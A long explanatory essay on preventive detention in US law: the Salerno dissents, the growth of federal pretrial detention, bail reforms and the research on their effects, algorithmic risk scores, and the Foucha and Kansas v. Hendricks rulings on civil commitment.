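Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, thought the Court should not have decided the case. A jury had convicted Salerno on unrelated charges in November 1986, and a judge had sentenced him to 100 years in prison in January 1987, so the government no longer needed a pretrial order to hold him. Three days after the sentencing, apparently with the government's consent, the judge ordered that Salerno's bail status in that case stay the same. By law, a judge may grant bail to a convicted person during an appeal only after finding that he is not dangerous. Marshall concluded that the judge had in effect found Salerno not dangerous in order to keep alive a dispute about whether he was dangerous. Rehnquist answered that Salerno had not begun serving the sentence and was still in jail under the detention order.

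Cafaro was not in jail. He had secretly become a government informant in early October 1986 and was soon free on a $1 million bond that required no payment up front. Fried told the justices in his brief only that Cafaro had been "temporarily released for medical treatment" and was still subject to the detention order. Marshall thought the episode showed how the government could abuse preventive detention. Prosecutors had called Cafaro too dangerous to release, but they seemed to drop that concern once he agreed to work for them.

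Marshall attacked the majority's distinction between regulation and punishment. He imagined Congress finding, plausibly, that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime and that much violent crime happens at night. Congress then lets courts impose a dusk-to-dawn curfew on anyone without a job. It does not mean to punish the unemployed, and preventing violence is a legitimate goal. Marshall argued that, by the majority's reasoning, the curfew would be mere regulation and the Constitution would allow it.

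He was equally scornful of the Eighth Amendment holding. He argued that a ban on excessive bail would mean little if judges could refuse bail altogether, because a defendant stays in jail whether a judge sets bail at $1 billion or denies it.

Marshall argued mainly from the presumption of innocence. Suppose the government proves that a defendant is dangerous, detains him until trial, and then loses the trial. Everyone agrees that it must release him, even if the proof of danger is as strong as ever. But the law considers him just as innocent before trial as after acquittal, so Marshall saw no reason why an untested charge should let the government hold him. He thought detention to prevent flight was different, because the power to try someone includes the power to make sure he appears.

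Justice John Paul Stevens dissented separately because he did not want to rule out all preventive detention. He thought the government might be able to detain someone briefly if it was virtually certain that he would otherwise kill a group of people, and he left open whether police could impose a limited curfew in a crisis. But he argued that Salerno's indictment had not made him any more dangerous, and that a danger great enough to justify detention would justify it whether or not the person had been charged.

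### Would the safeguards stop the curfew?

Marshall's curfew would fail under the majority opinion as a whole. Most unemployed people are not violent, so confining all of them to their homes at night would be excessive, and Rehnquist required proof that each person confined was a threat. Marshall is right, though, that the distinction between regulation and punishment does little to prevent such a law. Nearly any confinement has some purpose other than punishment, and legislators rarely announce that they want to punish people who have not been convicted.

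Congress could also fix the curfew's defects by giving each unemployed person a lawyer, a hearing, written reasons and an appeal, and by imposing the curfew only on those whom the government proved dangerous by clear and convincing evidence. The curfew would then have all the procedural safeguards that Rehnquist praised, and it would be milder than jail. The important remaining difference would be that these people faced no criminal charge.

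Fried effectively accepted that the charge was essential. He wrote that a law for locking up "dangerous" people outside the criminal justice system would "raise serious constitutional difficulties", but that the Bail Reform Act was different because detention began and ended with a prosecution. The majority's argument therefore depends on what a charge adds to the evidence of danger.

One possible answer is that a charge is evidence of dangerousness. Someone whom a grand jury has good reason to suspect of a violent crime is, on average, more likely to be violent than someone it has no reason to suspect. The presumption of innocence does not necessarily forbid this inference, because the Court had held in *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979) that the presumption is a rule about proof at trial and does not govern detention beforehand. But Stevens's objection still applies, because the inference depends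 on the evidence behind the charge, and the government could present that evidence without filing a charge.

A better answer is that requiring a charge limits the government's power, because it keeps the number of people who can be detained small and leads to a trial that ends the detention. In *Foucha*, the Court relied on the act's narrowness and time limits when it refused to treat *Salerno* as support for open-ended confinement. This defense holds only if few defendants are detained, trials come reasonably soon, and the charges are sound.

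### What became of the "carefully limited exception"

Rehnquist wrote that "liberty is the norm" in American society and that detention before trial is "the carefully limited exception". At first the act mostly changed how courts detained people, as judges openly denied bail where they had previously set it high to keep defendants in jail. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (1988) compared federal defendants from the last five months of 1983 with those from the same months of 1985. The share held without any option of bail rose from 1.7 percent to 18.8 percent, while the share held because they could not pay bail fell from 22.1 percent to 10.1 percent. Overall, the share detained until trial rose from 23.8 percent to 28.9 percent.

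Detention then kept growing. In the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table H-14*, federal courts held 76.2 percent of defendants for the whole pretrial period and released 23.8 percent. In late 1983, they had released 76.2 percent and held 23.8 percent. The two sets of records cover slightly different kinds of cases, but that could not account for such a large change.

The 2025 figure also overstates how often judges detain people as dangerous, because it includes those held as flight risks. Slightly more than half the defendants were in the country illegally, and courts held about 98 percent of them. Immigration authorities would often have taken them into custody anyway, and most immigration charges do not qualify for a detention hearing on grounds of danger. Without these defendants, the share held was 53.9 percent, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table H-14B*, which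 is still more than twice the share of all defendants held in 1983. The rate was similar in the federal court in Washington, D.C., which the national tables omit. That court held defendants until the end of the case in 48 percent of cases filed in fiscal 2025, according to the Pretrial Services Agency's *Release Rates for Pretrial Defendants in the United States District Court* (2026).

Detention rates vary widely by district. Courts in the Western District of Arkansas held 16.7 percent of defendants, while those in the Eastern District of Tennessee held 84.7 percent, again not counting defendants in the country illegally. Differences in the cases must explain part of this gap, but both districts apply the same statute.

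In a 2024 study, *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates Revisited*, the federal pretrial officials Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp found little sign that a more dangerous group of defendants explained the national rise in detention. Between 2001 and 2022, the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction fell from 39 percent to 29 percent. Weapons and sex offenses became more common but remained a small part of the caseload. Judges also grew stricter with people facing the same charge. In 1985 they detained 33 percent of defendants charged with drug offenses that carried a possible ten-year sentence, and by 2024 they detained 63 percent.

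Austin and colleagues put much of the blame on a part of the 1984 act that *Salerno* did not examine. For some charges, including most serious drug offenses and violent crimes committed with a gun, the act tells judges to presume that no conditions of release would be enough. This presumption applied to about 43 percent of federal cases in 2022, excluding those of undocumented defendants. It is legally quite weak, because the defense has to offer only some evidence against it and the government must still persuade the judge that detention is necessary. In practice, though, judges may treat it as a reason to detain. In *Freedom Denied*, researchers at the University of Chicago Law School argue that jailing defendants before trial has become the norm in federal courts. They write in an extract published by the magazine *Reason* that courts "misunderstand and misapply" the presumption.

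Austin and colleagues tested its effect on about 346,000 defendants whose cases began between fiscal 2016 and 2022. They sorted the defendants with the federal courts' actuarial instrument, which places people in five groups by their risk of missing court, being arrested again or having their release revoked.

| Risk group | Released, no presumption | Released, presumption applies |
|---|---|---|
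| 1 (lowest) | 86.3% | 63.8% |
| 2 | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 48.9% | 42.9% |
| 4 | 27.0% | 26.4% |
| 5 (highest) | 13.8% | 15.5% |

The presumption made the most difference for people with the lowest risk scores and almost none for those with the highest, whom judges usually detained anyway. Among released defendants in the lowest group, 0.4 percent were arrested for a violent crime whether or not the presumption applied. We can't tell from this comparison how the detained defendants would have behaved, and judges may have had good reasons to think them riskier than their scores indicated. Still, a rule aimed at dangerous people is hard to defend when it mainly affects those who seem least dangerous. A committee of federal judges endorsed narrowing the presumption in 2017, but bills introduced in Congress in 2021 and 2023 did not pass.

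Federal prosecutors also ask for detention in most cases. Excluding immigration cases, they recommended it for 68.3 percent of defendants in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table H-3A*. The courts' pretrial officers, who interview defendants and advise the judge, recommended it for 55.8 percent. The courts detained 61.3 percent of defendants in non-immigration cases, according to *Table H-14A*.

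Detention before trial has also grown longer. In 1985 it averaged about 53 days, excluding cases that lasted more than a year. In the year to September 2025 the average was 317 days and the median was 223, down from 252 a year earlier, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table H-9A*. In the Eastern District of New York, which includes Brooklyn, the median was 615 days. The juveniles in *Schall* could be held for about 17 days. Rehnquist's argument that the Speedy Trial Act keeps detention short is much weaker than it was in 1987, and the question of length, which he left open in a footnote, now matters to far more people.

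The number of people in federal detention will probably rise further. Kang-Brown (2026), in a briefing for the Prison Policy Initiative, reports that the Trump administration expects to book 250,000 people into federal custody in fiscal 2027, up from fewer than 100,000 in 2024. Almost 110,000 of them would face immigration charges, so much of this growth would have little to do with predictions of violence.

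### Cash bail and detention in the states

*Salerno* also matters to states that want to stop using money bail, because they need another way to hold dangerous people. The 1984 act offers a model. In September 2023 Illinois became the first state to abolish money bail completely. Its Pretrial Fairness Act lets judges detain people after a hearing, but it narrowed the range of eligible charges and raised prosecutors' burden of proof. Olson, Stemen and colleagues report in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* that jail populations fell substantially in the first year.

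The decline did not last everywhere. Quarterly admissions to the jail in Cook County, which includes Chicago, rose 40 percent between late 2023 and mid-2025, according to *What's Driving Increases in the Cook County Jail Population*. The number of people a state detains under such a law can change while the law stays the same, because it depends on how many cases prosecutors file, how often they ask for detention and how often judges agree.

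Other governments have moved toward more detention. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to list states and cities that had largely ended cash bail, and told federal agencies to identify grants they could withhold from those places. In November 2025 Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail to people accused of certain violent or sexual felonies if prosecutors show by clear and convincing evidence that release would endanger the public. The Court approved the same standard of proof in *Salerno*.

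Some defendants are jailed before trial on charges that prosecutors later drop. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Research in 2025 Covers Broad Array of System Practices* describes a court review in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque. Judges there granted 60 percent of prosecutors' requests for detention. In 37 percent of the cases where judges ordered detention, prosecutors later dropped the charges, after the defendant had spent a median of 120 days in jail. The trial that was supposed to justify holding these defendants never took place, though a dropped charge does not prove that a defendant was innocent or harmless, since witnesses can disappear and evidence can weaken.

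## Does jailing defendants before trial prevent crime?

A defendant in jail cannot rob a shop, so detention before trial must prevent some crime. How much it prevents depends on how many detained people would have offended if released. Most released defendants are not arrested again before trial. *The US Pretrial System*, a research review by Dobbie and Yang (2021), reports that police rearrested 16 percent of released felony defendants within a year, about half of them for misdemeanors. These figures cover the 75 largest US counties in 2009. Detention may also cause later crime if people lose their jobs or homes while in jail.

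As with psychiatric patients, simply comparing detained defendants with released ones is misleading, because judges tend to detain the people who already seem riskiest. Researchers can adjust for the charge and the criminal record, but judges also see things that no dataset contains, such as how a defendant behaves in court. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017), a study of Harris County, Texas, found that the cruder adjustments in earlier research made detention look more harmful than it was.

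### Strict judges and lenient judges

Some large cities assign bail hearings to judges more or less at random, and those judges differ in how often they detain similar people. In Philadelphia, one of six magistrates decides (Stevenson 2016). Researchers can use these differences as Emanuel and colleagues used differences between emergency doctors in Pittsburgh.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge jails 300 and the strict judge jails 400. If police later rearrest 200 of the lenient judge's defendants and 190 of the strict judge's, researchers can estimate that the 100 extra detentions reduced the number of people rearrested by about ten, without knowing which ten.

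As in Pittsburgh, researchers must assume that the bail judge affects later events only through the decision to detain. This is more plausible where a different judge handles the trial and sentencing, as in many of these cities, but strict bail judges might also order more drug testing or supervision for the defendants they release. Researchers must also assume that a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge would, which is false if one judge is stricter on drug charges and another is stricter on assaults.

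### Crime prevented now and added later

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) applied this method to more than 420,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami, most of them arrested between 2007 and 2014. They counted defendants as detained if still in jail three days after the bail hearing, so some of the "detained" were released before their cases ended. The table shows their main estimates, as reported by Dobbie and Yang and in the American Economic Association's *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018).

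| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Missing a court date | −15.6 |
| Rearrest before the case ended | −18.9 |
| Rearrest after the case ended | +12.1 |
| Conviction | +14.0 |
| Guilty plea | +10.8 |
| Formal employment three to four years after the hearing | −9.4 |

Detention prevented a good deal of crime while it lasted, but much of that gain disappeared afterward. Subtracting one rearrest figure from the other suggests a net benefit of about seven percentage points, but police can arrest the same person in both periods, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of the net effect. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found no clear net effect on future crime.

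In *The Unintended Impact of Pretrial Detention on Case Outcomes*, Leslie and Pope (2017) found a similar pattern by comparing judges in nearly a million New York City cases. Detention reduced rearrests while a case was open but increased them in the two years after it closed, which mostly offset the reduction.

The Harris County results are less favorable to detention. Heaton and colleagues studied more than 380,000 misdemeanor cases from 2008 to 2013. They adjusted for the bail amount, the offense, and the defendant's background and criminal record, rather than comparing judges. They then checked their results using chance differences in timing, such as the day of the week of the bail hearing, which can affect whether relatives raise the money in time but shouldn't affect how dangerous the defendant is. Within 18 months, people who had been detained faced about 30 percent more new felony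 charges than similar people who had been released.

One plausible reason for the difference is that misdemeanor cases end quickly. A week in jail can prevent crime only during that week, but it can leave someone out of work for much longer. Longer detention in felony cases would prevent more crime during the case, though it might do more damage afterward. The Harris County study's method is weaker than random assignment, because an unrecorded difference between detained and released people could explain part of the result.

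If police watch people with recent convictions more closely, some of the increase in arrests and charges after detention may come from closer policing rather than more crime.

### Guilty pleas and lost jobs

The findings on convictions are more consistent. Leslie and Pope found that detention raised the chance of conviction by 13 percentage points for people charged with felonies, close to the 14 points found in Philadelphia and Miami. Stevenson's estimate for Philadelphia alone was 6.6 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In Harris County, detained defendants were 25 percent more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were released.

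Guilty pleas account for about three-quarters of the extra convictions in Philadelphia and Miami. A person in jail on a minor charge can often go home at once by pleading guilty, because the sentence does not exceed the time already served, while fighting the case could mean staying for weeks. Consistent with this, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found no significant increase in incarceration after the case ended.

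This doesn't show how many of those who pleaded guilty were innocent. Some released defendants may escape conviction because witnesses lose interest or prosecutors drop weak cases. Either way, the bail decision changes who gets a criminal record. Leslie and Pope estimate that higher detention rates among minority defendants explain 40 percent of the gap between Black and white defendants' rates of being sentenced to prison.

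The criminal record may also explain the loss of work. The 9.4-point fall in employment equals a quarter of the employment rate among released defendants, and it appeared three to four years after the hearing, long after detention itself would have kept anyone from work. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang think employers avoid people with convictions, and that losing legal work leads some of these people back to crime. Their data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

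They also roughly estimated the net cost of detaining a typical borderline defendant at $55,143 to $99,124, counting jail costs, the cost of finding people who miss court, crime before and after the case ends, and lost earnings. The estimate leaves out the value of freedom to the defendant and any crime that the prospect of detention deters among people who have not been arrested.

### Which defendants the estimates cover

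Like the Pittsburgh results, the comparisons between judges cover only borderline cases. In Philadelphia and Miami, about 13 percent of defendants were borderline, and they were much more likely than others to face misdemeanor or nonviolent charges. The estimates are therefore a good guide to what would happen if courts released somewhat more people, but not if they released nearly everyone.

They also mostly concern defendants held because they had not paid bail. In the 75 largest counties in 2009, 34 percent of felony defendants stayed in jail for that reason, while judges refused bail altogether to only 4 percent. A judge who sets bail is willing, at least in principle, to release the defendant if it is paid. *Salerno* dealt with people who were denied any chance of release because the government had proved at a hearing that they were dangerous. Detention could prevent much more crime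 in that group, if judges can identify who belongs to it.

### Could an algorithm choose better?

The same amount of detention would prevent more crime if courts chose more accurately whom to detain. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The model used the defendant's charge, criminal record and age to predict behavior after release. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the main outcome was missing court, which the paper calls "crime" for short.

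The model had the same problem as every other study, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers first assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. That assumption would be wrong if judges had detained people because of warning signs missing from the records, so the researchers also used the differences between judges.

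The researchers began with defendants whom lenient judges had released, and whose later behavior was therefore known. They had the model pick the riskiest of them to jail until its detention rate matched that of stricter judges. Then they compared how many of the remaining defendants had missed court with the stricter judges' results, and the model did better. The test doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because it only removes people from a group whose outcomes are known.

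In the wider simulations, which did use guesses about detained people, the model cut "crime" by up to 24.7 percent without increasing detention, or cut detention by up to 41.9 percent without increasing "crime". These gains were possible because judges had released almost half of the people in the riskiest 1 percent. Rearrests for violent crimes also fell in the simulations. These results assume that courts would follow the model, but judges are free to ignore it.

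### Giving judges a risk score

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what happens when judges can ignore advice based on an actuarial instrument, the Public Safety Assessment. The instrument uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal record to score the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of violence. A separate formula turns these results into a bail recommendation.

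*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judicial officer the score only if the number was even. The officer then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", a promise to return that requires no payment. In the first 1,891 cases, giving the officer the score had little overall effect on the officer's decisions or on what defendants did.

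The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the score changed decisions modestly. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the officer had the score and 58 percent when the officer did not. But across the whole trial, defendants were accused of a new crime while their cases were pending in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent of cases without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

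Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The instrument may not have sorted people well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that it would change the behavior of about 5 percent of defendants. If so, even a perfect forecast could not have improved results much. The trial is weak evidence about the effects of jailing people, because many people who get cash bail pay it and go home.

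The trial data also let researchers compare the judicial officer with the instrument. Because chance decided which cases came with the score, the cases with and without it should have contained the same share of people who would offend if released without bail. If fewer such people offended in one group, the officer must have imposed bail on more of them in that group. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to the early data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the score did not make decisions more accurate. Following the instrument automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the officer, mainly because it would have imposed bail on more people who would not have offended. Replacing the officer with a large language model also gave worse results.

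The two projects tested different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Kleinberg and colleagues. Their model drew on far more detailed patterns than a nine-item score can, and their simulations used its predictions to decide who went to jail. In Wisconsin, an officer who already released about three-quarters of defendants without cash bail received a simple score as advice. The New York results show that better selection is possible, but not that courts will achieve it by adopting a risk score.

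In a second trial of the same instrument, in four Utah counties, judges were much harsher than the instrument recommended. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Judges imposed cash bail against the instrument's recommendation in 52.7 percent of all cases when they lacked the score and 46.1 percent when they had it. The paper's breakdown implies that police arrested or cited roughly 16 percent of defendants for a new offense within two years when the judge lacked the score and 17 percent when the judge had it. That small difference could be due to chance, and it is at least consistent with judges having demanded bail from many people who did not need it.

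### What happened when courts used less money bail

Bail reforms affect many more people than the borderline defendants in the judge studies, so they can show the effects of larger changes in pretrial detention. Their results are harder to interpret, though, because crime and policing also change from year to year.

Kentucky began automatically releasing people arrested for low-level offenses, with no bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that the program cut total hours in detention by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Some of the additional missed court dates may be avoidable. Dobbie and Yang cite research in which cheap text-message reminders greatly reduced missed dates.

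Results in California were worse at first. During the COVID-19 pandemic, emergency orders set bail at zero for many charges. In the first ten weeks, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC), the share of people rearrested within 30 days rose by 8.2 percentage points, from an average of 14.6 percent. Most of the increase came in the first six days after arrest, when many of these people would previously have been in jail. Detention prevents such crime while it lasts, but a 30-day study cannot detect any benefit from letting people keep their jobs.

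Deepak Premkumar found that felonies accounted for California's increase in rearrests, but he found no evidence that violent felonies rose. In counties that kept the orders for at least a year, the orders had no significant average effect on total rearrests over that year, but the increase in felony rearrests persisted. Ending the orders did not significantly reduce rearrests, which is hard to explain if the orders alone had caused the increase. The pandemic had disrupted courts, jails and policing at the same time.

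Some bail reforms have little effect on how many people are detained. In Philadelphia, prosecutors stopped asking for money bail on many charges, and judges released more people without requiring payment. Most of those people would have paid a small amount and gone home anyway, so the overall release rate stayed the same. Dobbie and Yang report that missed court dates and new crimes did not rise significantly. This suggests that having money at stake did little to improve defendants' behavior, as the Wisconsin researchers suspected.

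In Harris County, by contrast, the share of people arrested for misdemeanors who stayed in jail until their cases ended fell from more than 60 percent in 2015 to about 10 percent later, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*. Convictions fell and dismissals rose, as expected from the earlier study by Heaton and colleagues. The center links the bail reform to better public safety, but a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes.

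*Less Jail, More Safety?* (Center for Justice Innovation, 2026) has the same problem. It concludes that reducing the use of jail in New Orleans and in Lucas County, Ohio, can make the public safer, but those reforms combined a risk score with community treatment and other programs. The treatment might have reduced crime even if jail use had not fallen.

New Jersey and Illinois went furthest in replacing money bail with hearings on whether a defendant is dangerous. In New Jersey, which made the change in 2017, the share of defendants arrested for a new crime while awaiting trial rose from 12.7 percent before the reform to 13.7 percent after it, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Releasing people pretrial doesn’t harm public safety*. In 2020, police rearrested only 0.6 percent for a serious violent offense. The one-point rise is small, but even at an unchanged rate, releasing more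 people means more crimes before trial.

Olson and colleagues found that jail populations in Illinois fell after the 2023 reform, but this shows only that courts detained fewer people. The reform's effect on crime is harder to measure because the law took effect statewide on a single day, leaving no county under the old rules for comparison. Researchers can compare Illinois with other states or study defendants from just before and after the change. They will also need to follow people for years after their cases end, since the judge studies found much of detention's harm in that period.

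## Why may people be confined after serving a sentence for a sexual offence?

Detention before trial lasts only until the verdict. Confinement after a sentence has no such endpoint, so a state that wants to keep holding a prisoner because he is dangerous needs a different justification. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that dangerousness alone was not enough to hold a sane person indefinitely. States that wanted to confine sex offenders after their sentences therefore had to prove something in addition to dangerousness.

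### The limit in *Foucha*

Terry Foucha entered a married couple's home in Louisiana with a .357 revolver, intending to steal. He chased the couple out and fired at police officers as he fled. In October 1984 a court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a secure psychiatric hospital. Four years later the hospital's superintendent recommended his release, and a panel there reported that he had shown no sign of mental illness since he arrived.

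One of the doctors who examined Foucha for the court thought that drugs had probably caused a psychosis that was now over. Foucha still had an antisocial personality, which the doctor described as untreatable but not a mental disease. He had been in several altercations at the hospital, and the doctor would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that he was safe. Louisiana law required Foucha to prove that he was not dangerous, so the doctor's reluctance was enough for the court to send him back to the hospital.

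The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Foucha in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992). Justice Byron White reasoned that a state may not keep someone in a mental hospital as mentally ill when it admits that he isn't. Louisiana also couldn't punish Foucha, because a court had acquitted him, but it could have prosecuted him for any assaults on other patients.

Louisiana relied on the pretrial detention ruling in *Salerno*. White answered that the federal bail law was narrow, put the burden of proof on the government and limited how long detention could last, whereas Louisiana's law put the burden on Foucha and set no time limit. He also warned that if the state could hold Foucha because he had a personality disorder that might lead to crime, it could hold any convict with a similar disorder after his sentence ended. He thought that would be "only a step away" from a system that confined people for being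 dangerous instead of for proven crimes.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast the fifth vote but wrote separately to limit the ruling. She thought a state might be allowed to hold a person who had been acquitted by reason of insanity and was now sane, if the length and kind of detention fitted the danger he posed, but it could not hold him as a mental patient without "some medical justification". A legislature that wanted to confine dangerous people in treatment facilities after their sentences therefore had to connect the danger to a mental condition.

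### The Kansas law

Washington had already made that connection in 1990 with the term "mental abnormality", and Kansas copied its law in 1994. In the preamble, Kansas legislators repeated Washington's finding that these offenders had no mental disease that qualified them for ordinary commitment. They described the offenders as having "anti-social personality features" that existing psychiatric treatment could not change, and as likely to offend again. They also wrote that rehabilitation in prison was unlikely to work and that treatment would take a very long time. These offenders were much like Foucha, whom the Court had recently ruled Louisiana could not hold.

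The act defined a sexually violent predator as someone convicted of or charged with a sexually violent offense who had a mental abnormality or personality disorder that made further "predatory acts of sexual violence" likely. It defined a mental abnormality as a "congenital or acquired condition" that affected a person's emotions or self-control and predisposed him to sexually violent offenses to such a degree that he was a menace to others. Every condition is either congenital or acquired, so those words exclude nothing. The rest of the definition is partly circular, because it identifies the abnormality by the danger the abnormality is supposed to explain.

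The law's procedural requirements were stricter than its definition of who could be committed. The prison had to notify the local prosecutor 60 days before releasing someone who might qualify, and the prosecutor then had 45 days to decide whether to ask a court to commit him. If a judge found probable cause, the prisoner went to a secure facility for evaluation and then to a trial, where the state had to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. A prisoner who could not afford a lawyer or an expert examination received both at public expense. The state would hold a committed person until his condition had changed so much that he was "safe to be at large". The court had to review the case every year, and he could petition for release at any time.

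### Leroy Hendricks

Kansas first used the act against Leroy Hendricks, who had abused children for most of his adult life. The U.S. Supreme Court described his record in *Kansas v. Hendricks*. He pleaded guilty to indecent exposure in 1955 and was jailed briefly in 1957 for lewdness involving a girl. In 1960 he molested two boys while working for a carnival, served two years in prison, and was soon arrested again for molesting a seven-year-old girl. In 1965 a state psychiatric hospital discharged him as "safe to be at large", the phrase Kansas would later use as its test for release. Shortly afterward he assaulted two more children.

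Hendricks returned to prison in 1967 and refused treatment there. After his parole in 1972, he started another treatment program but abandoned it, then abused his stepdaughter and stepson for about four years. His last conviction, in 1984, was for taking indecent liberties with two 13-year-old boys. He had served nearly ten years and was about to move to a halfway house when the state asked a court to commit him.

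Hendricks chose a jury trial, and his testimony helped the state. He agreed that he was a pedophile and was not cured. He said he hoped not to molest children again, but that he "can't control the urge" when stressed. He said the only sure way to stop was "to die", and he dismissed treatment with an obscenity. The jury unanimously found that he was a sexually violent predator, and the judge ruled that pedophilia counted as a mental abnormality.

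The Kansas Supreme Court reversed the commitment. It held that substantive due process requires a state to prove mental illness as well as danger, and that a "mental abnormality" was not a mental illness. The judges accepted the legislature's statement in the preamble that these people did not fit the ordinary commitment law. They concluded that the act's overriding aim was to keep sex offenders away from the public. They called treatment "incidental, at best", and thought the act's promises of it "somewhat disingenuous".

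### Why the majority sided with Kansas

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling five to four on June 23, 1997, in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, 521 U.S. 346. Justice Clarence Thomas, who had dissented in *Foucha*, wrote the opinion. The other three *Foucha* dissenters and O'Connor joined him.

Thomas did not overrule *Foucha* and accepted that danger alone is "ordinarily not a sufficient ground" for indefinite commitment, though he did not explain when it might be. The commitment laws the Court had previously upheld also required something else, such as mental illness or, in a Minnesota law upheld in 1940, a "psychopathic personality". Thomas reasoned that these extra requirements limit commitment to people whose condition makes them dangerous beyond their control. He thought the Kansas act did the same because it required an abnormality or disorder that makes self-control "difficult, if not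 impossible".

Hendricks objected that Kansas legislators, not psychiatrists, had invented the term "mental abnormality". Thomas replied that the Constitution does not require any particular label. Psychiatrists disagree about what mental illness is, and courts have long used words such as "insanity" and "competency" differently from doctors. In Hendricks's own case, the American Psychiatric Association told the Court that his condition did not meet the mental illness requirement, while the Menninger Clinic, a psychiatric hospital, said that it did.

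Thomas is right that lawmakers may define legal terms for themselves, but the term "mental abnormality" does little to limit whom the state may confine if a legislature can use it to commit people who it says have no mental disease. The limit has to come from the requirement that the person lacks control. Hendricks easily met that requirement because he had admitted that he lacked control. Thomas wrote that this admission, together with the prediction of future danger, distinguished Hendricks from other dangerous people who should perhaps be dealt with only through the criminal courts.

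The Court still had to decide whether the commitment was a second punishment. If so, it would violate the Constitution's ban on double jeopardy, meaning a second prosecution or punishment for the same offense. It would also violate the ban on ex post facto laws, which impose new punishment for past crimes, because Hendricks had committed his crimes before the act existed. Both bans apply only to criminal punishment, so Kansas would win if the commitment was civil. As in *Salerno*, the Court first considered what the legislature intended. Kansas had put the act in its probate code and called the process civil, and Thomas required the "clearest proof" to overcome that choice.

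Thomas found no such proof. He argued that the act was not meant as retribution, because past crimes served only as evidence of a person's condition and future danger, and people who had never been convicted could also be committed. Nor was it meant as a deterrent, he argued, because people who cannot control themselves are unlikely to respond to a threat of confinement. Kansas said that it held people committed under the act in much the same conditions as other committed patients. Thomas did not think the lack of an end date showed an intent to punish, because release depended on whether the person was still dangerous and the state had to prove its case again each year.

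Hendricks also argued that confinement without real treatment was really punishment. Thomas thought the Kansas court's ruling left it unclear whether Hendricks could be treated, so he addressed both possibilities. If Hendricks could not be treated, the state could still confine him to protect others, just as it can quarantine someone with an incurable infectious disease. If he could be treated, it was enough that treatment was a secondary aim of the act. Thomas was not surprised that the program was thin, since Hendricks was the first person committed. The state's lawyer told the Court that residents were now receiving about 31 hours of treatment a week.

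These two answers make it hard for a committed person to win by showing that treatment is poor. But Justice Anthony Kennedy, who joined the majority, wrote that treatment provisions adopted as a sham would suggest that the state's real purpose was to punish.

### Kennedy's warning

Kennedy also wrote separately that he expected the law could often mean confinement for life in practice, because professionals who treat pedophilia may be reluctant to say that a patient has improved or to promise that release will be safe. Some of the act's supporters did not mind, including a Kansas task force member who had told legislators that the bill might mean a life sentence and added, "SO BE IT."

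Kennedy accepted that a life sentence might have been right for Hendricks, but he thought a criminal court should impose it. He worried that prosecutors might agree to a short sentence in a plea bargain, regret it later, and use civil commitment to prolong the confinement. He warned that the Court's precedents would not support these laws if states used them for retribution or general deterrence, or if "mental abnormality" proved too imprecise a category to justify detention. The majority needed his vote, and he thought that evidence about how the laws worked might one day lead to a different ruling.

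### Breyer's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the dissent, but he agreed with Thomas about the mental abnormality requirement. Breyer noted that many professionals considered pedophilia a serious disorder, and that Hendricks was unusually unable to control himself and plainly dangerous. Justices John Paul Stevens and David Souter joined this part of the opinion, so eight of the nine justices accepted that Kansas could treat Hendricks as mentally ill for purposes of commitment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined only the rest of the dissent.

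The four dissenters thought Kansas was punishing Hendricks again. Breyer argued that a state that confines someone because of a treatable disorder, without wanting to punish him, would try to treat the disorder. Kansas insisted that pedophilia was treatable, but when it committed Hendricks it had not funded any treatment, contracted with anyone to provide it, or hired qualified people to run the program. The acting head of the program later said that Hendricks was getting "essentially no treatment" and had wasted ten months.

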